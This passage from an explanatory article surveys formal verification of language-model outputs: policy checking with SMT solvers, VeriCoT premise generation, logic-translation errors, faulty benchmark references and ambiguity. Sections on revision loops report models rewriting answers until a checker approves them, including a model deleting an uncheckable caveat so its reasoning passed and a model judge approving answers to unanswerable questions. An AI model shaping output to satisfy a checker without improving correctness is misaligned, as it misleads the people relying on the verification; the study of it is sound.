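| Can she enter? | yes | no |

In the first assignment the visitor buys three packs of credits. The policy model takes the tax out of her budget, whereas the table adds it to the cost. Her $35.40 budget therefore leaves $32.18 to spend in the model. After paying $9 for the packs, she has $23.18 in cash and $15 in credits, a total of $38.18, which is just above the fee. The two assignments are hard to compare because `finalAdmissionFee` holds the fee before tax in the first and after tax in the second. A reader who looked only at that variable would think credits made the visit more expensive.

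Because both assignments satisfy the rules and the premises, the finding is "satisfiable", meaning the chatbot's claim is consistent with the policy but not entailed by it. AWS describes satisfiable answers as incomplete rather than wrong, which is generous here because the visitor asked whether she could get in, and there is a way for her to. The formula treats the number of credits as an unknown fact about her, but she can choose it.

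The two assignments show how to repair the answer. If the chatbot wrote "Without credits, $35.40 is not enough", the translation would include the premise `(= customerCredits 0)`. The first assignment would no longer satisfy the premises, and the claim would become valid. A better answer would tell her to buy three packs.

An and colleagues also gave the policy and the exchange to two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked whether the answer was valid. Both judged it valid. They calculated $35.75 correctly, but rejected credits because the discount was smaller, without working out the price with credits. A newer model might well do that calculation, and a single example can't show how often a model acting as judge would miss a case like this.

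### Rewriting an answer until it passes

A finding comes with rules or assignments, which a program can pass to a language model with a request for a better answer. An and colleagues tried this on policies from six businesses, after people had corrected the policy models. The share of answers that the service found valid rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds.

Within five rounds, 83% of the invalid answers became valid, compared with 69% of the satisfiable ones, 40% of those with no translation and 25% of the ambiguous ones. None of the impossible answers became valid, which makes sense if the contradiction lies in the question or the rules, because changing the answer can't remove it. For the ambiguous and untranslated answers, An and colleagues found that revising the policy model, for example by adding a missing variable, was more effective.

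The service itself judged whether a rewritten answer was valid, and every extra round gives it another chance to approve a wrong answer. A separate, somewhat reassuring experiment included 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source text. After up to ten rounds of rewriting, the service had approved an answer to one of them. When a single call to Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the answers and gave the feedback instead, it eventually approved answers to all 14.

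### Facts that nobody wrote down

The Answer Verifier can use only what is in the policy model and the exchange. Much ordinary reasoning also relies on facts that appear in neither, such as how to work out someone's age from their year of birth. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, have a language model supply these missing facts as explicit premises. Their method, VeriCoT, checks a whole chain of thought, step by step, and keeps a growing list of formulas it has accepted. For each step it does the following:

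1. A language model translates the step into SMT-LIB using the existing vocabulary. If the vocabulary lacks a concept, the model declares new symbols and tries again, up to three times. If that fails, the step is *untranslatable*.
2. The solver tests whether the accepted formulas contradict the step. If they do, the step is a *contradiction*.
3. The solver tests whether the step follows from the accepted formulas. If it does, VeriCoT accepts it and goes on to the next step.
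4. If the step neither follows nor conflicts, a language model proposes premises that would support it, drawn from the question, the source text or common sense, and translates them. The solver throws out any premise that conflicts with the accepted formulas.
5. The solver tests the step again with the remaining premises. If it still doesn't follow, the step is *ungrounded*.

Another language model can then judge the new premises. It checks whether the source text supports the premises credited to it and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable in context. A chain of thought passes only if every step passes.

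Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a benefits rule. A child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies in 2023. The language model reasons in four steps:

| Step | Formula | Premise that VeriCoT adds |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | The same formula, from the question |
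| He is at most 18 in 2023 | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)), from common sense |
| Children of 18 or younger who live with a parent qualify | ∀x (age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x)) → Qualifies(x)) | The same formula with "< 21" in place of "≤ 18", from the source text |
| So Charlie qualifies | Qualifies(charlie) | None |

At the second step, the vocabulary has a function for the year of birth but none for age, so the model first marks the phrase as untranslatable. It then declares `(declare-fun age_in_year (Person Int) Int)`, which gives a person's age in a given year, and translates the phrase on the next try. The step still doesn't follow without the common-sense premise that relates ages to birth years. The third step is narrower than the actual rule, but it follows from the rule because anyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21.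 The fourth step needs no new declarations or premises.

If the second step had put Charlie at 15 at most, the formulas above would not produce a contradiction, although Feng and colleagues remark that VeriCoT would have found one. The premise only says that he is at most 18, so he could be 15. The solver would find the step consistent but unproved, and VeriCoT would have to reject it as ungrounded. To get a contradiction, the language model would also need to propose the premise that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

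The verdict depends heavily on which premises the model proposes. In the first step, the added premise is identical to the step itself, which is harmless because the question contains that fact. But a model could support a false step in the same way, by proposing "Charlie is at most 15" as common sense. The solver would find this premise consistent with everything accepted so far, and the step would follow from it. Only the judge, or a person reading the list of premises, could catch the error.

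The judge, also a language model, accepted between 87% and 96% of the premises attributed to the source text, depending on the dataset, and between 84% and 93% of the common-sense ones. It reads each premise in English rather than as a formula, so it can't detect a premise that is true in English but wrong in SMT-LIB. It is also unclear whether a reader should grant a true but unstated premise, especially in law, where the author may have left it out on purpose.

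### How well VeriCoT's approvals predict right answers

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model, on ProofWriter, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and tax-law questions from SARA. Precision is the share of passing chains that end in the right answer, and accuracy is the share of all chains that do.

| Dataset | Questions | Chains that passed | Precision | Accuracy |
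|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

A pass is informative on ProofWriter, where nearly half the chains passed and about one in seventeen of those had a wrong answer, compared with one in four of all chains. The evidence from BioASQ and SARA is much weaker. About 86 chains passed on BioASQ and 56 on SARA. These gave only two to four more right answers than the same number of randomly chosen chains would, which could easily be due to chance.

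The measure is also indirect, because a chain can reach the right answer through a bad step. In one ProofWriter puzzle, the model correctly concluded that a mouse visits a rabbit. On the way, it asserted that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of eating in the puzzle, although the text also has the rabbit eating the dog. VeriCoT correctly rejected the chain as ungrounded, but the precision figure does not reflect this.

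Most of the chains that VeriCoT passes depend on the premises it adds. When Feng and colleagues switched off premise generation, the pass rates fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. A simpler method translated each chain directly and tested only the inference steps for entailment. On SARA, its precision was 94.1%, higher than VeriCoT's, but it passed only 4.8% of the chains.

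A contradiction can come from the translation rather than the reasoning. In a BioASQ chain about delivering drugs through channels in cell membranes, VeriCoT translated a statement that the channels pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) as a strict limit. It also added the common-sense premise that large polymer drugs are heavier than that. The chain's last step had such drugs passing through the channels, so VeriCoT reported a contradiction. But another premise, also credited to the source text, uses the delivery of large molecules by this route as evidence that it works, so the contradiction may come from translating "up to 1,000" as a strict limit.

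Feng and colleagues also returned the errors to the model and asked it to revise its reasoning. Pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy changed by less than two points on each dataset, and fell on ProofWriter, so the revisions mostly made the reasoning easier to check without improving the answers. In one SARA chain, the model had written that there "might be jurisdictional implications", a possibility that VeriCoT couldn't express as a formula. The model deleted the remark, and the chain passed.

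## The errors models make and how often

Suo and Emami (2026), in *Quizzing the Translation*, sort errors of meaning into overstatements, where the formula adds something to the sentence's meaning, and understatements, where it leaves something out. For rules, overstatements are the dangerous kind. Some errors are both, because the formula adds one claim and omits another.

Language models, students and the experts who write benchmark formulas make many of the same mistakes, so examples from all three help show what to look for.

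### Conditionals and quantifiers

Students of logic often reverse "only if". Killich, Vehlken and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Mistakes In Modelling With Mathematical Formalisms Using LLMs*, give the sentence "Anna goes to the cinema, but Bob only goes if Celine does." With one letter for each person's going, the formulas are:

- Right: A ∧ (B → C)
- Wrong: A ∧ (C → B)

If Anna and Celine go and Bob stays at home, the sentence and the right formula are true, but the wrong formula is false.

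Language models also reverse a plain "if". GPT-4 generated the roughly 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas in a dataset called MALLS. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, found this mistake in its test data, for the sentence "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities":

- Wrong: ∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)))
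- Right: ∀x (Vacation(x) → ((BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)) → Relaxing(x)))

The sentence allows for a relaxing week in a dull town, but the wrong formula rules it out. In a company policy, the same mistake would turn a sufficient condition for a benefit into one that is necessary but not sufficient.

A translator can choose the wrong quantifier, put two quantifiers in the wrong order, use the wrong connective when translating "some", or fail to specify which things a quantifier covers.

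| Sentence | Wrong | Right | Situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding companies hold several companies | ∀x (Holding(x) → ∀y (Company(y) → Holds(x, y))) | ∀x (Holding(x) → ∃y (Company(y) ∧ Holds(x, y))) | The only holding company holds two companies out of three |
| Every student passed some exam | ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Passed(x, y))) | ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y))) | Two students passed one exam each, but not the same one |
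| Some musicians love music | ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)) | ∃x (Musician(x) ∧ Love(x, music)) | No musician loves music, and somebody is not a musician |
| If a song is not perfect, Sam will never play it | ∀x (¬Perfect(x) → ¬Play(sam, x)) | ∀x ((Song(x) ∧ ¬Perfect(x)) → ¬Play(sam, x)) | Sam plays only perfect songs, but also an imperfect game of chess |

The example about holding companies comes from Suo and Emami. Even its correct formula, which an expert wrote for FOLIO, is a little weak because "several" is translated as "at least one". Brunello and colleagues found the faulty formulas about musicians and songs among FOLIO's own reference formulas while working on *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* The error in the musician formula is the least obvious. An "if ... then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so a single non-musician makes the formula true,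 whatever musicians love.

Errors in quantifier order can also pass an automated check. The validation method in *FOL-Proof* (2026) certified the wrong order for sentences like "Some guard watches every door". The reference formula, ∃x (Guard(x) ∧ ∀y (Door(y) → Watches(x, y))), has one guard watching all the doors. The certified formula, ∀y (Door(y) → ∃x (Guard(x) ∧ Watches(x, y))), allows a different guard at each door. English arguably permits both readings, so this error is hard to distinguish from ambiguity.

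### Four patterns that resisted repair

Some errors survive repeated attempts to fix them. Amrollahi and colleagues had the model turn each Texas formula back into English, then translate that English into a new formula, and asked for repairs when the two formulas differed. The 26 rules that resisted repair showed four recurring patterns: compound conditions, exception clauses, conditional thresholds and gaps in the vocabulary. The researchers stopped after three rounds because the gains flattened quickly, and they attribute the remaining failures to the structure of the rules, not the limit on attempts.

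When a condition mixes "and" with "or", two translations can group its parts differently. For example, a traffic rule might let drivers pass on the right if the road is one-way, or if the vehicle ahead is turning left and the road is wide enough.

- Right: (OneWay ∨ (TurningLeft ∧ Wide)) → MayPass
- Wrong: ((OneWay ∨ TurningLeft) ∧ Wide) → MayPass

On a narrow one-way road, the right formula permits passing and the wrong one does not.

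Negation makes such conditions harder still. One FOLIO sentence describes something called K and draws a conclusion if K is "not beneficial to people and also not an apple", namely that K is a red fruit. Brunello and colleagues point out that the reference formula gets the condition wrong:

- Wrong: ¬(Benefit(k) ∧ Apple(k)) → RedFruit(k)
- Right: (¬Benefit(k) ∧ ¬Apple(k)) → RedFruit(k)

The wrong condition holds whenever K lacks one of the two properties. If K is a wholesome green pear, for example, the wrong formula requires it to be red. People also confuse the connectives themselves. In 334 (5.5%) of the 6,106 faulty student formulas that Killich and colleagues analysed, the student had written "or" instead of "and".

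An exception clause suspends a duty under some condition. In the Texas study, the model tended to restate the exception in English as a positive rule, which inverted the meaning of the next translation. For example, a model might restate "Drivers need not signal on an empty road" as "Drivers must signal unless the road is empty."

- Right: EmptyRoad → ¬MustSignal
- Wrong: ¬EmptyRoad → MustSignal

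If a driver on a busy road is exempt for some other reason, the right formula is true and the wrong one is false.

Exceptions that stand elsewhere in the document cause a different error, which An and colleagues met in Ryanair's refund policy. They asked about a passenger who did not travel on a flight that operated, because the airline had denied them boarding. The answer under test was "Yes, if you were denied boarding you are eligible for a refund." This is what the airline's text says, and the Answer Verifier translated the exchange faithfully:

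```
Premise:     (and didFlightOperate
                  (not didPassengerTravel)
                  (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING))
Conclusion:  isRefundEligible
```

But two rules in the policy model clash for such a passenger, one refusing the refund and the other granting it, so the service returned the finding "impossible" for a true answer. The answer "No" would have received the same finding, because the clash does not involve the conclusion. The no-refund rule has to contain the exception:

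```
(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)
         (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING)))
    (not isRefundEligible))
```

With this rule the answer is valid. Each of the policy's other special circumstances needs a similar condition.

The error was visible because the program had added the exception to the policy model as a separate rule, and the service listed the two conflicting rules. If the program had missed the exception entirely, nothing would have conflicted with the no-refund rule, and the service would have rejected the correct answer and approved a chatbot's false statement that the passenger gets nothing.

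A conditional threshold is a number that depends on something else. According to Amrollahi and colleagues, the translation often drops the dependency. Suppose the limit for trucks is 60 miles per hour by day and 55 at night. For every vehicle v and time t, the formulas are:

```
Wrong:  (=> (= (kind v) TRUCK) (<= (speed v t) 60.0))
Right:  (=> (= (kind v) TRUCK)
            (<= (speed v t) (ite (night t) 55.0 60.0)))
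```

The operator `ite` means "if ... then ... else", so the limit is 55 when it is night and 60 otherwise. A truck doing 58 at night breaks the law, but the wrong formula allows it.

When the vocabulary lacks a predicate that the text needs, the model uses the nearest available one. For example, if a wildlife rule forbids possessing a protected animal, and the vocabulary has a predicate for hunting but none for possession, the model translates the rule as a ban on hunting.

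```
Wrong:  (=> (protected_by_code a) (not (hunts p a t)))
Right:  (=> (protected_by_code a) (not (possesses p a t)))
```

Someone who finds an injured protected owl and keeps it breaks the rule without hunting anything. The model can't write the correct formula until someone adds a `possesses` predicate.

A gap in the available symbols can also leave most of a sentence's meaning out of the formula. FOLIO has a sentence about the 1973 film *Westworld*, in which robots malfunction and start killing visitors. The reference formula is just About(westworld, robots), which would also be true of a film about friendly robots. OpenAI's o3-mini, given the same symbols, could add only the year.

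### Whole numbers and duplicate names

SMT-LIB distinguishes whole numbers from real numbers, and choosing one or the other can change what a rule means. For example, a club's rule might be "A motion passes if at least half of the members vote for it."

```
Wrong:  (=> (>= votes (div members 2)) passes)
Right:  (=> (>= (* 2 votes) members) passes)
```

The SMT-LIB operator `div` divides whole numbers and drops the remainder, so half of seven members becomes three. If a model uses `div` to translate the rule that a motion needs votes from at least half the members, the formula lets a motion pass with three votes out of seven, and a checker would approve the false claim that it passed.

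A variable can have the wrong type even if the formula is right. Suppose a handbook grants leave after more than 12 months' service and the policy model declares `tenureMonths` as a whole number. An employee with twelve and a half months qualifies, but the translator has to round her tenure to 12 or 13. If it writes 12, the solver can't prove that she qualifies. Declaring the variable as a real number avoids this.

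Two names for one concept can also block a proof. One FOLIO story has premises about people who often perform in school talent shows, and a conclusion that Bonnie is one of them. The premises used the predicate PerformOftenIn, and the original conclusion used another:

- Wrong: InThisClub(bonnie) ∧ Perform(bonnie, schoolTalentShow)
- Right: PerformOftenIn(bonnie, schoolTalentShow)

The original conclusion used Perform, so no premise about PerformOftenIn could prove it. In the same story, Bonnie is spelled "bonne" in one place and "bonnie" in others. Brunello and colleagues repaired both faults by hand. Declaring the vocabulary in advance would have exposed the misspelling, since a solver rejects undeclared symbols. It would not have exposed the mismatch between Perform and PerformOftenIn if both were declared.

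### Which kinds are most common

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) gives error counts for a set of failed translations. Linear temporal logic joins whole statements with connectives and adds operators such as "always" and "eventually".

| What went wrong | Count |
|---|---|
| The formula omits a phrase of the requirement | 32 |
| A basic statement is badly formulated | 29 |
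| The formula can be true although the requirement is violated | 23 |
| A temporal operator is missing | 18 |
| A declared statement is never used | 12 |
| A basic statement is in the negative | 8 |
| The formula contains an implication that the requirement lacks | 7 |
| A connective or temporal operator is misused | 6 |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 |

Some formulas had several errors, so these numbers measure how common each kind of error is among failures, not how often translation fails. Only 2 of the 137 entries are syntax errors, which a parser catches. Omissions are the largest group, and they make a rule too strong if a condition is missing or too weak if a consequence is missing.

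### How often a single sentence comes out right

The most careful measurement of plain translation skill comes from *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, which tested models from 2024 and 2025. Brunello and colleagues gave the models the symbols to use, had Z3 compare each formula with the reference, and averaged the results over five runs of each request.

The sentences were 159 exercises from a university logic course, which describe arrangements of geometric blocks and have well-checked solutions, and 1,565 premises from FOLIO's training data.

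| Model | Logic-course exercises | FOLIO premises |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |

The FOLIO formulas are simpler, averaging 1.8 connectives and quantifiers, compared with 2.6 for the exercises. So the lower scores on FOLIO are probably due more to the reference formulas than to the sentences.

FOLIO is public and a model might have memorised it, so Brunello and colleagues added a test with new material. They created up to eight altered copies of each reference formula, changing one connective, quantifier or negation in each, and asked the model to pick the formula closest to the sentence. o3-mini chose correctly for all of the exercises and 95% of the FOLIO sentences.

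In a harder test, the model had to rank seven formulas, with the reference and an equivalent formula at the top and two versions of the negation at the bottom. o3-mini succeeded on 89% of the exercises and 82% of the FOLIO sentences, and GPT-4o-mini on 32% and 44%. So although GPT-4o-mini could usually write a correct formula, it did not reliably recognise when two formulas meant the same thing, which is a reason not to let a small model judge translations.

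Per-sentence accuracy overstates how reliably a model translates a whole document. If errors were independent, a translator that gets 80% of sentences right would translate a six-sentence story without a mistake about a quarter of the time. At 94% per sentence, it would do so about two-thirds of the time.

### Faulty reference formulas

All these scores depend on the reference formulas. Brunello and colleagues found the 93 faulty ones in FOLIO by reading the 302 premises on which both GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini had failed in all five runs. For example, the reference for "Each building is tall" was ∀x (Building(x) → ¬Tall(x)), and o3-mini was marked wrong for leaving out the negation. If o3-mini's formula was right in all 93 cases, its corrected FOLIO score would be about 86% instead of 80%. FOLIO may contain more faulty references, because nobody checked the premises on which either model matched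 the reference in at least one run.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (June 2026), Brunello and colleagues had two reviewers with mathematical training examine all 275 entries in FOLIO's validation data and the first 100 of the 1,000 MALLS test entries, which MALLS's creators describe as human-checked. Each reviewer examined half of the entries and then checked the other's half.

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
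| Entries reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formulas | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| of these, wrong syntax | 29 | 3 |
| of these, wrong meaning | 88 | 39 |

The reviewers initially disagreed about the correctness of 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries. They settled these cases by discussion, so the exact counts depend somewhat on judgment. As a control, they reviewed 213 logic-course exercises and found no wrong formulas.

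The 42.5% error rate for FOLIO is much higher than the earlier estimates, largely because some entries are whole stories. Of the 275 entries, 202 are single conclusions and 73 are stories of about six sentences, and one bad sentence makes the whole story count as faulty. If each faulty story has only one bad sentence, the 117 faulty entries amount to about 18% of roughly 640 sentences. The rate is higher if some stories have several. It is reasonable for a checker to be this strict, since one wrong premise can be enough to create a false proof.

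To measure how much the errors had distorted scores, Brunello and colleagues then asked three models to translate the same texts twice, once with the original vocabulary and reference formulas and once with the corrected ones.

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |
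| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |

Scores rose by 11 to 23 points on FOLIO and by 16 to 20 on MALLS after reviewers corrected the answer keys. Part of the gain may come from the cleaner vocabulary, which the reviewers also corrected. Gemma 4, the newest and strongest of the three models, gained most on both datasets. It led Qwen3-30B by about 3 points on the original FOLIO and by about 16 on the corrected version. A faulty answer key makes good models look more alike than they are, because it marks more of the better model's correct translations as wrong.

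Even with corrected references, Gemma 4 got a quarter of the FOLIO entries wrong, though some of those are not real errors because the sentence may allow several readings. It scored 82.7% on the FOLIO entries that the reviewers considered unambiguous and 93.9% on those in MALLS.

The faults affect more than translation scores. FOLIO also labels each conclusion as true, false or unknown given its story, and researchers use these labels to score the final answers of systems such as Logic-LM. The reviewers changed 17 of the 202 labels. If FOLIO's other parts have similar faults, differences of a few points between systems on FOLIO mean very little. Vossel and colleagues, among others, also trained translators on MALLS, so a fine-tuned model may have learned some of its mistakes from GPT-4.

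### Rewording the sentence

Rewording a statement can change the result of translating it, even when the content stays the same. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2026) tested this on mathematics with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from 2024 and 2025. They used competition problems from MiniF2F, written for the proof assistant Isabelle, and mathematical statements from ProofNet, written for the proof assistant Lean. Each model wrote an English version of every formal statement. Both models then translated the original English and the new versions into the formal language. The table gives the share of first attempts that compiled, meaning the proof assistant accepted them as well-formed.

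| Translator and benchmark | Original English | GPT-4o-mini's version | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, MiniF2F | 12.3% | 20.9% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ProofNet | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MiniF2F | 10.7% | 12.7% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ProofNet | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

Rewording the problems sometimes raised and sometimes lowered how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet's formal statements compiled. With ten attempts per problem, it produced at least one compiling statement for 57.8% of MiniF2F problems in the original English, 53.3% when GPT-4o-mini had reworded them and 70.9% when Claude had reworded them itself.

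The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the models wrote their versions from the formal statements rather than the English, which probably made some versions easier to translate back. Second, Moore and Shah checked whether the meaning survived only by comparing embeddings, and average similarity to the original ranged from about 62% to 78%. Dropping a word like "only" can change a statement's meaning but would hardly change its similarity score, so some of the variation could come from changed meaning rather than changed wording.

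The percentages don't apply to SMT-LIB, because it is much harder to write a statement that compiles in Isabelle or Lean than a short policy rule that parses. But sensitivity to wording would matter a great deal for a policy checker, because two customers could ask the same question in different words and get different verdicts.

### Models of 2026

Newer models make far fewer errors, at least in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated mathematical statements into Lean, with one attempt per statement and no tools. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled 94.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5's 96.0%. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations. When GPT-5.2 did the translating under the same conditions, 20.7% of its translations were accepted.

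Most of the remaining rejections were mistakes by the judge, GPT-5.2, which had rejected formulas that were equivalent to the expected one but written in an unusual way. A two-stage review of the compiled translations it had rejected found 1 real translation error among GPT-6 Astra's 25 and 3 among Claude Opus 5.5's 29. Even counting translations that only one stage flagged as wrong, each model had 4 errors, or at most 1.8% of all its statements.

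The models probably make somewhat more errors than these figures suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the first stage of the review and so judged its own work, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Accepted translations can also be wrong. For *MechGeo* (2026), three experts examined 200 geometry statements that Claude Opus 4.8 had written in Lean, all of which compiled. A program then searched for counterexamples and refuted 22 of them (11%) because of errors the experts had missed. The refuted statements left out conditions that a human reader takes for granted. Some failed in degenerate cases, such as a triangle whose corners all lie on one line, and others got the order of points wrong.

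Models also still produce malformed output. In one test set in *FOL-Proof* (November 2026), 1,288 of 3,000 model translations into first-order logic (43%) were malformed. Such rates depend heavily on the model and the required format.

For legal text, the best recent evidence is a small check of Claude Opus 4.6 on the Texas rules. A member of the Texas team with training in formal methods compared 25 of the model's formulas with the original rules, without knowing which had passed the consistency test. Amrollahi and colleagues report that 21 captured the rule's meaning. The other four each had one detail wrong, such as a bound, a qualifier or the scope of a condition. The sample deliberately included many rules that had failed the consistency test, so the true error rate is probably lower than 4 in 25. But a single wrong bound can make a checker approve a false claim.

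## Ambiguity and unstated assumptions

A formula can differ from the reference formula and still be right, because many English sentences have more than one meaning. Brunello and colleagues reviewed FOLIO and MALLS, and called a sentence ambiguous if, with the vocabulary fixed, a reader could defend two or more non-equivalent formulas. By this test, 49 of the 275 FOLIO entries (17.8%), 51 of the 100 MALLS entries, and 18 of the 213 logic-course exercises were ambiguous.

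A formula can be wrong even when the sentence it translates is ambiguous. For 37 of the 49 ambiguous FOLIO entries and 19 of the 51 in MALLS, the reviewers also judged the reference formula wrong, presumably because it fitted none of the meanings they would have accepted. It is hard to tell whether a sentence is ambiguous, though. The two reviewers at first disagreed about this in 10.2% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS entries, more often than they disagreed about whether a formula was correct.

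### Kinds of ambiguity

Each sentence below can reasonably be translated into two different formulas, and the last column describes a situation in which only one of them is true. In the row about the lights, t is any time and b is the moment when the blue light comes on.

| Kind | Sentence | One reading | Another reading | Situation that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifier scope | Every rover will never enter a hazardous area | ∀x ∀y (Rover(x) ∧ Hazardous(y) → ¬Enters(x, y)) | ∃y (Hazardous(y) ∧ ∀x (Rover(x) → ¬Enters(x, y))) | All rovers avoid one dangerous crater, but one drives into another |
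| Attachment | The man saw the boy with the telescope | Saw(man, boy) ∧ Has(boy, telescope) | Saw(man, boy) ∧ Used(man, telescope) | The man looks through a telescope at a boy who has none |
| Grouping | The man drank and ate or swam | (Drank ∧ Ate) ∨ Swam | Drank ∧ (Ate ∨ Swam) | He only swam |
| Reference | Mary saw the woman and she smiled | Saw(mary, w) ∧ Smiled(mary) | Saw(mary, w) ∧ Smiled(w) | Only Mary smiled |
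| Vague term | x is positive | x > 0 | x ≥ 0 | x is 0 |
| Time limit | The red light is on until the blue light comes on | ∀t (t < b → Red(t)) | ∀t (Red(t) ↔ t < b) | The red light stays on after the blue one comes on |
| "Or" | James either takes the database course or has a part-time job | Course ∨ Job | (Course ∨ Job) ∧ ¬(Course ∧ Job) | He does both |

The rover sentence simplifies an example from *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), in which each rover "can guarantee" its safety. The reading that starts with ∃ is nearly useless as a safety rule because it lets a rover enter every hazardous area but one.

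Attachment matters in rules that list people. "Employees and contractors with a badge may enter" might require a badge of everyone or only of contractors:

- ∀x ((Employee(x) ∨ Contractor(x)) ∧ Badge(x) → MayEnter(x))
- ∀x (Employee(x) ∨ (Contractor(x) ∧ Badge(x)) → MayEnter(x))

If the company meant the stricter rule but the policy model contains the looser one, a checker will accept the claim that an employee without a badge may enter.

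"Or" usually allows both options in a requirement ("bring a passport or a driving licence") but often allows only one in an offer ("a refund or a voucher"). The sentence about James comes from *LOGICPO* (2025), where models translated the exclusive "or" as inclusive and the answer to the puzzle was still correct.

Different readings of a vague term may need different symbols. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) gives the example of "seniority", which can mean age, rank or date of joining, each of which also needs a threshold. If a policy model has a variable for the joining date but none for rank, every translation of "seniority" will use the joining date, even when the word refers to rank.

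It can be unclear whether a numerical range includes its end points. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had a language model translate the safety requirements for a dialysis machine several times. For a fluid temperature between 33°C and 40°C, one formula allowed both end points, another allowed neither, and another allowed 40°C but not 33°C. Two other requirements set thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it is unclear which one applies at exactly 200 mL/min.

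An and colleagues list ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits among the causes of wrong translations. For example, they could not tell from Ryanair's refund policy what happens if someone dies on the day of travel rather than before it.

The sentences about the telescope, the swimmer and Mary come from *Zero and Few-shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023), which tested whether language models of that time would give both meanings of such sentences. In most of the tests, a model's five most probable outputs never included both correct formulas and tended to be variants of a single formula.

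Newer models can be just as one-sided. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a programming task about two words that does not specify whether the answer should be true or false when the second word is empty. Qwen3.6-Flash translated the task through two intermediate languages. The translations through each language largely agreed with one another, but the most common reading differed between the two languages. A checker that used only one language would have missed the ambiguity.

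### A second reading of the park policy

Many ambiguities never matter because every real case comes out the same under each reading. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) therefore rates policies by their "consequential ambiguity", which is how much people would disagree about whether a particular action complies, however vague the wording sounds. The park policy is seriously ambiguous by that standard.

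The chatbot told a senior with $35.40 that she could not afford a low-season visit. The service's finding was "satisfiable" because she can get in for $35.34 by using 15 credits. That price depends on the sentence "A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense." An and colleagues take the final expense to be what the visitor spends, which is $32.125 with 15 credits. But a ticket office might add tax to the price of admission before asking how the visitor wants to pay. The tax would then fall on the whole fee of $38.125. An and colleagues do not discuss this reading, and the calculation below is not theirs:

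- Fee with 10% tax: $41.9375
- Paid with 15 credits: $15
- Paid in cash: $26.9375
- Price of the credits: $9
- Total cost to the visitor: $35.9375, or about $35.94

The total cost for each number of credits is as follows:

| Credits used | Tax on what the visitor spends | Tax on the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $35.75 | $35.75 |
| 5 | $39.74 | $39.94 |
| 10 | $37.54 | $37.94 |
| 15 | $35.34 | $35.94 |

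If credits can cover at most half of the fee before tax, she can't use 20 of them. With tax charged on the fee, every option costs more than her $35.40, so the chatbot's claim is entailed and the finding is "valid". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, which both judged the answer valid, would have been right under this reading.

The result also depends on the interpretation of the cap on credits. If the "final admission" includes the tax, the limit is half of $41.94, or $20.97. The visitor could then use 20 credits and pay $33.94 in all, and the result would be "satisfiable" again.

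Only the park can settle which reading it meant. If the park taxes what visitors spend but the policy model encodes a tax on the fee, the checker will approve an answer that turns away someone who can afford to enter. Translating the claim three times would not expose the problem, because the ambiguity is in the policy, which the service translates once.

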